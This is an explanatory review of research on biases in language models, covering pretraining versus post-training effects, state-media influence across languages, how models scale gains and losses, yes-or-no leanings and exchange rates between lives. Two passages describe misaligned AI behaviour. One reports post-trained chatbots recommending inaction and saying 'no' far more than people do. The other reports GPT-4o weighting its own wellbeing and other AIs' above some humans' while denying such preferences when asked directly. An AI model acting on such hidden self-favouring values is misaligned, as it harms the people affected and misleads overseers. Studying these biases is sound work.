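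Two biases picked out of 32 after the fact are weak evidence, especially when the scores vary so much between seeds. The three negativity scores for OLMo with Tulu-2 were −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10, and the model that OLMo's developers had tuned on the same data scored 0.16. Still, we can't tell from the general conclusion about pretraining where a particular skew in judging harm comes from.

### What "pretraining" covers in this experiment

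OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and tokenization as well as in training text. Cross-tuning can therefore trace a bias to what was fixed before instruction tuning, but not to the training text specifically. Itzhak and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unclear and list the corpus's make-up, filtering and tokenization as possible factors.

Their tuning was also lighter than the developers' own. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of new ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that their versions kept at least 85% of the improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but their versions reproduced the biases less fully. Google's tuned T5 has a belief bias of 0.50, while the lighter version on the same kind of data averaged 0.10. Lighter tuning leaves a model closer to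 its pretrained state, which could make pretraining look more important than it is.

Results from a second set of models partly address this objection. Other developers had made these models by tuning the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They had trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA. The models again grouped by base model. All the models in the study are small and old by current standards, and none had the long reasoning training that many developers now add.

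### Why a base model can look unbiased

Instruction tuning does not seem to be the only source of the belief bias in OLMo and T5. Before instruction tuning, OLMo's score was 0.04 and T5's was −0.03, both indistinguishable from zero. After their developers tuned them, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. Those scores alone would suggest that instruction tuning created the bias, but in the swap, OLMo's score stayed negative and T5's stayed positive even with the other model's data.

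Itzhak and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a latent bias from an observed one. In their account, pretraining gives the model the latent bias, and instruction tuning makes it visible in the answers. The latent bias is a hypothesis, because nobody measured it directly inside the models.

The base models' low bias scores may also reflect an inability to answer multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the base version of OLMo got 28.6% and the base version of T5 got 23.0%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. A model that cannot yet answer such questions will choose much the same way with or without a trigger, so its bias score will be near zero whatever it learned in pretraining. Similarly, in the colour experiments by Liu and colleagues, a large base model did far better once the prompt contained a few worked examples. A fair test of a base model needs a format in which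 it can answer ordinary questions correctly.

### Doing nothing and saying no

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about post-training. They studied omission bias, a preference for inaction over action, and yes-no bias, a tendency to favour one of those two words regardless of what it would mean.

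*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, and the models still showed both biases. The third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

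Cheung and colleagues worded questions about the Reddit conflicts in two ways, asking about either a behaviour or its opposite, so a consistent judge would switch between "yes" and "no". People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

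404 Media also reports a large omission effect in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate but that benefits many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. An adviser with this bias would recommend the same sacrifice far more often to someone already making it.

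In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had "induced the biases documented in our paper". He thinks asking people whether they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such inconsistencies, because each answer can seem reasonable on its own.

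Centaur is a useful control because it was fine-tuned but did not favour inaction. The bias therefore seems to depend on what the later training rewards or demonstrates. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it treats Meta's whole post-training as a single step, so it does not show whether the instruction examples or the human preference ratings were responsible. The comparison would also be weaker if base models show no bias only because they answer long dilemmas poorly.

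Models also tend to say "no" to questions that aren't about morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral questions, with options A and B, to yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In English, the yes-or-no wording increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, and models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Post-training could therefore make a model sound morally cautious by changing how often it says "no", without changing its assessment of the harm.

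### Whether the two results conflict

The studies ask different questions, which a simple equation makes clear. Suppose that a tuned model's score on some bias is a sum of four parts:

*score = m + p + d + e*

Here *m* is the average score of all tuned models, *p* is the deviation due to the base model, *d* is the deviation due to the instruction data, and *e* is chance. Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned models with each other. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes *m*, so their clustering can show that *p* is larger than *d* but cannot detect an effect common to all instruction tuning. If Tulu-2 and Flan had both shifted every model 0.3 towards saying "no", the distances between the models would have been the same.

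Cheung and colleagues compared one model before and after post-training, which would reveal a shift that post-training causes in many chatbots. Because they used only one base model, they could not show how much the size or direction of that shift depends on pretraining. Post-training may therefore make most chatbots favour inaction, and pretraining may determine which ones do so most.

The cross-tuning study also measured different biases. Its 32 do not include yes-no bias, and the closest to omission bias is status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Status-quo scores vary too much between seeds to be useful here. OLMo with Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with three different seeds. Meta's later training also included human preferences, while the cross-tuned models received only instruction data.

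The two results are compatible, and neither links a skew to particular training text. If a current chatbot advises against every risky operation, the evidence from Llama 3.1 suggests checking post-training first. If two chatbots with similar post-training differ in how much framing changes their answers, the difference more likely comes from their base models.

### Changing the text itself

To attribute a skew to training text, a researcher has to vary the text and hold everything else constant. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by continuing the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the politics of the added text.

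Feng and colleagues then trained the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The versions given extra pretraining on left-leaning text tended to be better at detecting hate speech against minorities, such as Black people, while those given right-leaning text tended to be better at detecting it against white people and men. Since the labelled examples were the same, the difference came from the extra pretraining. The size of the effect may be different in current systems, because these models are tiny by today's standards and developers now often ask a general chatbot whether a post is hateful without training it on labelled examples.

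Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment as part of *State media control influences large language models*, which examines whether governments that control the press thereby influence models trained by companies outside their control. They started with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had been trained on very little Chinese text and probably almost no Chinese state news.

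Researchers continued pretraining versions of Llama 2, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained newspaper articles that the government had scripted. The second contained other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date. The third was a random sample of Chinese web text that excluded material from the other two sets. The researchers then gave every version the same instruction tuning in English. GPT-4o compared the versions' answers to 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction tuning.

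After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the version trained on general web text called it an autocratic state.

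The matched articles cover similar events in the same language as the scripted ones, so the additional effect of the scripted articles probably comes from how they describe those events. Without this comparison, there would be other possible explanations: Chinese text in general might describe China more favourably than English text does, and news about party congresses might differ from other writing.

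The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that could exaggerate the effect. Waight and colleagues trained the model on the articles at the end of its pretraining, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Commercial developers mix such articles with trillions of other tokens. The researchers also used LoRA, though they repeated the experiment successfully on Llama 3.1. They present the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have measured its strength in commercial models.

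### Finding state media in a training corpus

Even if a type of text can skew a model, real corpora may not contain much of it. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of cleaned web pages, for overlap with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles.

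More than 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language pages, or 1.64%, repeated state media. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% depending on the name. A small overall share can therefore be misleading, because nearly a quarter of a model's training text on a particular subject could still come from state media.

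Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. Other sites had copied the rest, so a developer who excluded official sites would remove little of the material.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested the models for memorised text. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Such close copying suggests that the phrases were in the training data, but it does not show how often they appeared there.

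Other languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. In several languages with little text online, state media made up a substantial share of all web data, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur.

### One model in two languages

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the same model the same question in two languages. A model answering in Chinese relies more on Chinese text. If state media has skewed that text, answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Because the company and the model stay the same, this comparison rules out some explanations that would apply to a comparison between a Chinese chatbot and an American one.

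Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. On a similar set of questions about China, a model judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

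Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Vietnamese qualifies, for example, but Spanish does not, because no single government could dominate its media. They put about 134 political questions per country to four GPT and Claude models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's World Press Freedom Index score. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its national language favoured its government and institutions relative to the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the difference was close to zero or slightly negative.

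This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. The pattern remained when Waight and colleagues used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and when they used other measures of press freedom. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in each of the 37 languages, so the languages of countries without a free press do not make a model more positive about every government.

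Post-training is harder to rule out. Developers' feedback data is mostly in English, and a model may have learned to give balanced answers in English without learning to do so in Turkmen. The favourable answers would still come from the pretraining text, but uneven post-training would explain part of the gap between languages. People who live under a censored press may also choose to write favourably about their government or avoid criticising it, and researchers cannot distinguish this from scripted praise in a corpus. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes a related difficulty in comparing models from different regions, because the region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers all at once.

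The original models are now old, but an article in Good Authority on the research reports that the same audit was repeated on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 38 countries. In countries with less open media, answers in the national language were again more favourable to those in power.

The Chinese case is the best-supported link between training text and judgement in this area, because the researchers found the text in a corpus, produced the skew by training on it, and observed a matching skew in commercial models. They measured how favourably a model describes a government. Someone who asks in Vietnamese how much good a state dam project did, or how many people it displaced, might get a rosier estimate than someone who asks in English, but the audit did not test such estimates.

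A chatbot can also draw on state media it wasn't trained on, because many chatbots now search for documents and base their answers on them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that retrieving state media aimed at foreign audiences especially widened the differences between a system's answers in different languages. An auditor must therefore turn off search before attributing such a difference to training.

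## How models scale gains against losses

A model can report an accident's death toll correctly and still give the accident a misleading rating. Suppose it gives a harm rating of 7 out of 10 to an accident that killed one person and 8 out of 10 to one that killed 100. The order is right, but a planner who divided a safety budget in proportion to these ratings would spend almost as much on preventing the small accident as on preventing the large one.

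*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) used small sums of money to measure how nine post-trained models and one base model convert amounts into ratings.

### Rating one amount at a time

Each prompt described a game in which the model would pick one of two shapes at random. In some prompts, the correct shape would win a stated amount, such as £5, and the other would win nothing. The model rated how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Other prompts replaced the win with a loss. Each post-trained model rated all 20 amounts, from £0.20 to £12, in 30 separate runs. Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as a record of how a model translates outcomes into emotional language, and do not claim that models feel anything.

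They then fitted a curve to the ratings:

*rating = β × x^ρ*

Here *x* is the amount in pounds, and losses have a minus sign in front. The scale *β* is the rating of £1. The sensitivity exponent *ρ* determines how quickly the rating grows with the amount. If *ρ* is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, and if *ρ* is 0, every amount gets the same rating. Marks and Vollberg fitted gains and losses separately.

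| Model | Rating of a £1 gain | Rating of a £1 loss | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | −17.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | −13.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.8 | −21.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | −23.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.7 | −8.0 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.9 | −29.8 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | −12.7 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
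| Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | −15.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 26.7 | −23.0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

All the exponents are between 0.01 and 0.37. The standard estimate for people is 0.88, although it comes from choices between gambles rather than ratings. GPT-4o mini is the extreme case. It rates any win at about 48, almost regardless of its size.

Part of this flattening may come from the rating scale. A model rates a single amount without any indication of whether the next will be £12 or £12 million, and a scale that stops at 50 cannot be proportional over such a range. If a £1 million win scored 50, a proportional scale would put £12 at 0.0006. The ceiling does not explain every low exponent, because a £12 gain scores only about 30 on Kimi K2.5's curve. Marks and Vollberg did not test a wider or unlimited scale.

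### Rating amounts together

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano did the task in two other ways. In the memory condition, each prompt still asked about one amount but included the model's earlier answers. In joint evaluation, one prompt listed all the outcomes and the model rated them in a list. Marks and Vollberg repeated all three versions with a story about share prices, in which the model rated how it would feel to discover that it owned a share that had just risen or fallen by some percentage. The table gives the exponents for losses.

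| | Each outcome alone | With earlier answers | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, money | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-nano, money | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5-nano, shares | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.99 |

The exponents for gains rose similarly, to 0.96 and 0.98 for money. The averages in the middle column combine very different runs, some almost proportional and others almost a step function.

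The exponents most likely rose because the model could compare outcomes. In joint evaluation, the request for a bare list of numbers might itself have led the model to spread out its answers. But the exponents also rose in the memory condition, which kept the one-at-a-time format.

Joint evaluation is less impressive than it looks, however. In 25 of its 30 runs on money, GPT-5-nano just returned the stated amounts, rounded to whole numbers, so it rated winning £12 as 12 and losing £12 as −12. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings, and they are proportional to the amounts. But a model can copy amounts this way only when the items share a unit, and a broken leg, a wrongful arrest and a polluted river do not.

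### What the exponent does to a harm estimate

A loss 100 times larger gets a rating about 2.5 times worse with an exponent of 0.2 (100^0.2 ≈ 2.5), and about 87 times worse with an exponent of 0.97. These figures extend the curves slightly beyond the data, since the largest amount in the experiment was 60 times the smallest.

The town that had to choose between a chemical leak and traffic fumes shows how much this could matter. The leak would do 60 times as much harm as the fumes (20,000 × 0.3 against 1,000 × 0.1), but it is 90 times less likely, so the fumes are 1.5 times as large a problem. If a model rates how bad each outcome would be, and the town multiplies those ratings by the correct probabilities, an exponent of 0.97 makes the fumes 1.7 times as important as the leak, which is close to the truth. An exponent of 0.2 makes them 40 times as important.

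The town would still make the right choice, but only because the fumes were already the larger problem. If the true probability of a leak were 3%, the leak would be twice as large a problem as the fumes, but the model with an exponent of 0.2 would still rate the fumes as 13 times larger. A low exponent therefore favours dealing with small, frequent harms over large, rare ones.

An exponent below 1 also makes the total rating depend on how the victims are grouped. With an exponent of 0.2, the ratings of ten accidents that each kill ten people add up to about six times the rating of one accident that kills 100.

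In principle, anyone who knew the exponent could reverse the compression by raising each rating to the power 1/*ρ*, but this magnifies errors. With an exponent of 0.2, a rating 10% too high gives an amount 61% too high. With GPT-4o mini's exponent for gains, 0.03, the same error gives about 24 times the correct amount.

### Gains above losses

Eight of the nine post-trained models gave a £1 gain a stronger rating than a £1 loss. Marks and Vollberg call this "silicon gain amplification". In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, people rated gains and losses about equally. Llama 3.1 70B rated losses more strongly than gains for amounts below about £2, and gains more strongly above that.

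Because the curves are flat, a small difference in ratings can correspond to a large difference in money. Kimi K2.5 rated a £1 gain only 20% more intensely than a £1 loss, yet on its curve a loss has to reach about £3 to be rated as intensely as that gain. On Gemini 3 Flash's curve, a £12 loss scores −32 and a £1 gain scores 38, so anyone who judged a policy by adding up these ratings would approve of taking £12 from one person to give £1 to another.

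The asymmetry was less stable than the curvature. It disappeared in joint evaluation for GPT-5-nano, and it reversed slightly in Kimi K2.5's ratings of money, where losses counted more than gains. In the share-price story, it was significant only when models rated each outcome alone.

Marks and Vollberg consider two possible origins of the asymmetry. Post-training rewards agreeable answers, which might lead models to overstate how good a gain is. Models may instead learn it from ordinary text, because positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages. This would be a reporting bias towards good things, just as the web mentions race winners more often than losers.

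The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has not been post-trained, had an exponent of about 0.07 and an average scale of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. The scale was larger for gains in 62% of 60 runs. Post-training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the larger scale for gains.

Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary. The data came from an earlier version of the experiment that did not state the 50% chance, and the provider withdrew the model before they could run the corrected version. They also did not measure whether models trained on more positive text show a larger asymmetry. The evidence is consistent with the asymmetry originating in pretraining, but does not link it to particular text.

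### Choosing instead of rating

The models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. A typical question offered a choice between a guaranteed £0 and an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Marks and Vollberg used these choices to estimate each model's loss aversion, *λ*, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A *λ* of 1 means the two count equally, and estimates for people are around 2.

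Eight of the nine post-trained models had values between 0.88 and 1.19. The ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, had a value of 1.59, but none of the fitted curves described its choices well. The strong preference for gains seen in the ratings almost disappeared in these choices. Five of the models came close to calculating expected value, taking the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less.

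This does not prove that ratings and choices draw on different values. A choice always involves comparing two options, and comparison also weakened the asymmetry in most of the ratings. Marks and Vollberg also found that a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than the sums of money did. So a model may rate a benefit very highly in isolation but not choose it over avoiding an equal loss.

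### From money to deaths and injuries

A flattening curve can be reasonable for money, because an extra £10 means less to someone who has just won £1,000 than to someone who has won nothing. But if every life counts equally, the hundredth death is as bad as the first, so the exponent for deaths must be 1. By that standard, a curve that makes a model's ratings of money more like people's would skew its ratings of deaths.

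An experiment about winning £12 can't establish the exponent for deaths. Marks and Vollberg name domains beyond money as a next step. They also asked models about the models' own feelings, and a model might use a different scale for harm to other people. The effect of comparison is the finding most likely to carry over, because a model shown one accident, like a model shown one sum of money, has little to compare it with. A direct test would be to ask models to rate accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, first alone and then in a list.

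Some evidence from other subjects shows that models respond to the size of a harm or benefit. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave models decisions in which avoiding harm conflicted with operational goals. The models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more severe, although many still performed poorly on severe ones. This result doesn't show how much severity affects their decisions.

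Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey about how much people would pay for cleaner water. There is no correct price, so they checked the models' answers against predictions from economics, such as that fewer people should be willing to pay as the price rises and that the size of the improvement should affect how much they will pay. Two older models failed the most basic test, while the two newest passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score. Newer models may therefore be better at taking the size of a benefit into account. However, a model can pass the size test with an exponent well below 1, because its answers only have to change with the size of the benefit, not in proportion to it.

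*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that models labelled more sentences as harmful when they judged each one separately than when the sentences were part of a long text. This may be because a mildly rude sentence looks harmless next to a harmful one, but models may also overlook sentences in a long text. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of comparison than the money experiment.

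### Yes-or-no answers lean the other way

Models exaggerated gains when rating money, but a yes-or-no question can push a model towards the negative answer. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared ratings with yes-or-no answers in five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They prompted each model to answer as a survey respondent with a particular background.

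In the first experiment, the models judged 210 statements on subjects such as abortion and the date of Thanksgiving. When they rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers were on the supportive side of the midpoint. When they had to answer yes or no, support fell to 60.7%. Support was also lower when the models answered with the digits 1 and 0, whichever digit meant support, so a bias against the word "yes" does not explain the whole drop.

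A stricter threshold might explain some of it. Someone could rate a proposal 6 out of 10 and still vote against it without contradicting themselves.

The second experiment used 213 news headlines that people had already rated from negative to positive.

| Answer format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Arbitrary letters, K and L | 24.6% |
| "Yes" means positive | 23.2% |
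| "No" means positive | 59.3% |

The models tended to judge headlines negatively and also to answer "no". When "no" meant a positive judgement, these tendencies conflicted, and the tendency to answer "no" was stronger. The models therefore rated the same headlines as mostly negative or mostly positive depending on which question the evaluator asked.

Lu and colleagues also compared the answers with the human ratings. The yes-or-no and letter answers had a significant negative bias, but the 1-to-6 ratings had no significant bias. With only five models, though, the estimate for these ratings is too uncertain to rule out a moderate bias.

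The researchers did not compare base models with their chatbot versions, so the source of the negative lean is unknown. The models are unlikely to have copied it from people's survey habits, because people tend to lean the other way. In one survey of Honduran households, respondents were 13% more likely to say "yes" when given only two options than when given a scale.

The two studies tested mostly different models on different questions, so the contrast between them is tentative. Still, both suggest that a model can be called "optimistic" or "pessimistic" only for a given question format. For example, a model may favour the benefits when a health agency asks it to rate a drug's benefits and risks separately, but lean towards "no" when the agency asks, "Should we approve this drug?"

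### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Approving a drug also raises the question of whether causing harm should count for more than allowing it. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 100 deaths and cause 10. Rejecting it because of the deaths it would cause makes sense only if each of them counts for more than ten deaths from the disease.

Lee and colleagues test for this kind of preference by counting how often a model recommends doing nothing in both versions of a paired scenario, such as the one about the injured deer. The count does not measure how much more weight the model gives to harm from acting. In these scenarios, the person about to act is never the decision-maker's boss, because a model might let a boss go ahead out of deference.

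Within each of three model families, the larger model was less likely to do nothing both times. The rate fell from 55% to 30% between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, from 49% to 11% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and from 27% to 17% between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Training may differ between versions, so size may not be the cause. Across five other models, the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. These five averaged 7.5% on a random sample of scenarios that were not selected for moral disagreement.

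The benchmark cannot distinguish a bias towards inaction from a bias towards the word "no", because doing nothing means answering "no" in both versions of every scenario. Lee and colleagues found that models answered "no" to both versions more often in scenarios that divided their simulated moral philosophers, but a bias towards the word could also matter most when the choice is otherwise close. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in some versions, so that "yes" means doing nothing, would separate the two biases. Cheung and colleagues measured them separately in their study of moral advice and found both.

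Even a real preference for inaction is a bias only by some moral standards. Answering "no" twice is inconsistent if only outcomes matter, but someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it could defend both answers. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that either acting or not acting is morally better.

Whether a model reasons before or after answering also affects the result. In the main test, the eight original models had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, and on average they chose to do nothing both times in 30% of cases. When they reasoned step by step first, the rate fell to 14%. When they gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again, it rose to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with "no" may use its later reasoning to defend that answer.

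When models reasoned first, consistent answers increased only from 64% to 72%, because the share of cases in which models inconsistently recommended acting both times rose from 6% to 14%.

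## Whose lives count for more in model choices

An estimate of total harm usually gives every affected person the same weight. When researchers make language models choose between saving people from different groups, the choices often imply unequal weights. The best-known figures come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this ratio from a large set of choices, not from a direct statement by GPT-4o, and its size depends heavily on the method of calculation.

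### From choices to an exchange rate

Each prompt described two states of the world, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer. In one, 600 people from one group might be saved from terminal illness, and in the other, 500 people from another group. The model had to answer with a single letter. Researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

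The order of the options matters because models often choose by position when they have no firm preference. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat "always A" as a sign of indifference and average over the two orders, which makes it a 50–50 tie. Across many models, this averaging improved predictions of choices they had held back from the fit.

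A Thurstonian model then converts the choices into a scale. It assumes that each outcome has a utility, a number for how strongly the language model favours it, and that this number varies randomly from one choice to the next. For outcome *x*, the utility has mean *μ(x)* and variance *σ²(x)*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )*

Here *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a standardised difference into a probability. If the two means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If they differ by the square root in the formula, it chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. A fitting program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices.

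To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes with different numbers of people from each group. They then fitted a curve for each group:

*U = a ln N + b*

*N* is the number of people, *b* is the utility of saving one person (since ln 1 = 0), and the slope *a* determines how quickly utility rises with *N*. Every doubling of *N* adds the same utility, so going from 10 people to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The researchers discarded any group whose curve fitted poorly.

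An exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two curves have equal utility. For *N₁* people from group 1 and *N₂* from group 2, this means

*a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂*

If both groups have the same slope *a*, the equation rearranges to

*ln(N₂ / N₁) = (b₁ − b₂) / a*

*N₂ / N₁ = exp( (b₁ − b₂) / a )*

When *b₁* exceeds *b₂* by three times the slope, the rate is e³, or about 20. On these curves, 20 people from group 2 then count the same as one person from group 1.

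### Why the ratios are fragile

The exponential function turns modest differences in utility into large ratios.

| Difference between *b₁* and *b₂*, as a multiple of the slope | Lives in group 2 equal to one in group 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 55 |

It does the same to errors. If the true difference is between 2.5 and 3.5 slopes, the rate is between 12 and 33.

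A high exchange rate can also come from a low slope. Suppose the utilities of saving one person from each of two groups differ by 0.6. The rate is 2.7 if the slope is 0.6 and 20 if the slope is 0.2. The difference between the groups is the same in both cases, but the number of people saved has less effect on the choices of the model with the lower slope. If the number had no effect and the model favoured one group even slightly, the exchange rate would be infinite. As with the flat ratings of money, a model can seem to hold an extreme value because quantity has little effect on its answers.

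*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure for lives saved by country and religion, and it includes a check for part of this problem. It tests whether saving more people from the same group gets a higher fitted utility. A model can pass even if its fitted utility rises very slowly with the number of people saved, so that slope would be worth publishing beside each rate.

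If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of people. Suppose group 1 has a slope of 0.3, group 2 has a slope of 0.2, and *b₁* is 0.4 higher than *b₂*. One person from group 1 then counts as much as 7.4 people from group 2, but 100 people from group 1 count as much as about 7,400, or 74 each.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities were stable. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded the questions, renamed the options, and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. However, their general list of outcomes is so varied, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, that a country's curve could shift by an amount equal to its slope without much effect on the correlation. That shift would multiply the country's exchange rate by 2.7.

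### What GPT-4o's choices implied

In values fitted to GPT-4o's choices, Nigerian lives ranked highest, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American lives. One Nigerian life was worth roughly 20 American lives. A similar analysis by religion found that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives.

A third comparison used quality-adjusted life years, where one year in full health counts as 1. GPT-4o's choices gave more weight to its own wellbeing than to that of a middle-class American, and more to the wellbeing of other AI systems than to that of some people. This result is harder to interpret than the choices between human lives because it isn't clear what a healthy year means for a computer program.

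Mazeika and colleagues call these results "morally concerning biases" and note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Their criticism is based on the norm that lives count equally whatever a person's nationality or religion, so every exchange rate between groups should be 1. People's own choices may not meet that norm either.

### A replication on newer models

In October 2025, the blogger Arctotherium reran the published code on ten newer models and added categories for race, sex and immigration status (*LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, 2025). The post is not peer-reviewed, and Arctotherium openly argues for a political reading of the results. It is still useful as an informal replication because its method is close to the original's.

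Most runs used questions about people saved from terminal illness. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning, because reasoning would have cost about 100 times as much. The table shows how many white lives carried the same weight as one life in another group, based on a fit to the models' choices.

| Model | Comparison group | White lives equal to one life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Black | 8 |
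| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | South Asian | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | South Asian | 17 |
| GPT-5 | All other groups | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Middle Eastern | 25 |
| GPT-5 Nano | South Asian | almost 100 |
| Kimi K2 | South Asian | 799 |
| Grok 4 Fast | All other groups | close to 1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and two DeepSeek models resembled GPT-5. Most models also favoured women over men, but by smaller ratios. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated a man's life as worth about two thirds of a woman's, while GPT-5 Mini favoured women by 4.35 to 1 and GPT-5 Nano by 12 to 1.

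The country results varied much more between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash's most favoured nationality, Nigerian, was only 33% above its least favoured, French. DeepSeek V3.2 was similarly even and ranked Americans first. GPT-5's results were almost perfectly equal, but its question was about people dying instead of people being saved. Arctotherium believed GPT-4o's original country results also came from the version about deaths. The published code suggests they came from the version about terminal illness, so the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may partly reflect the change of question.

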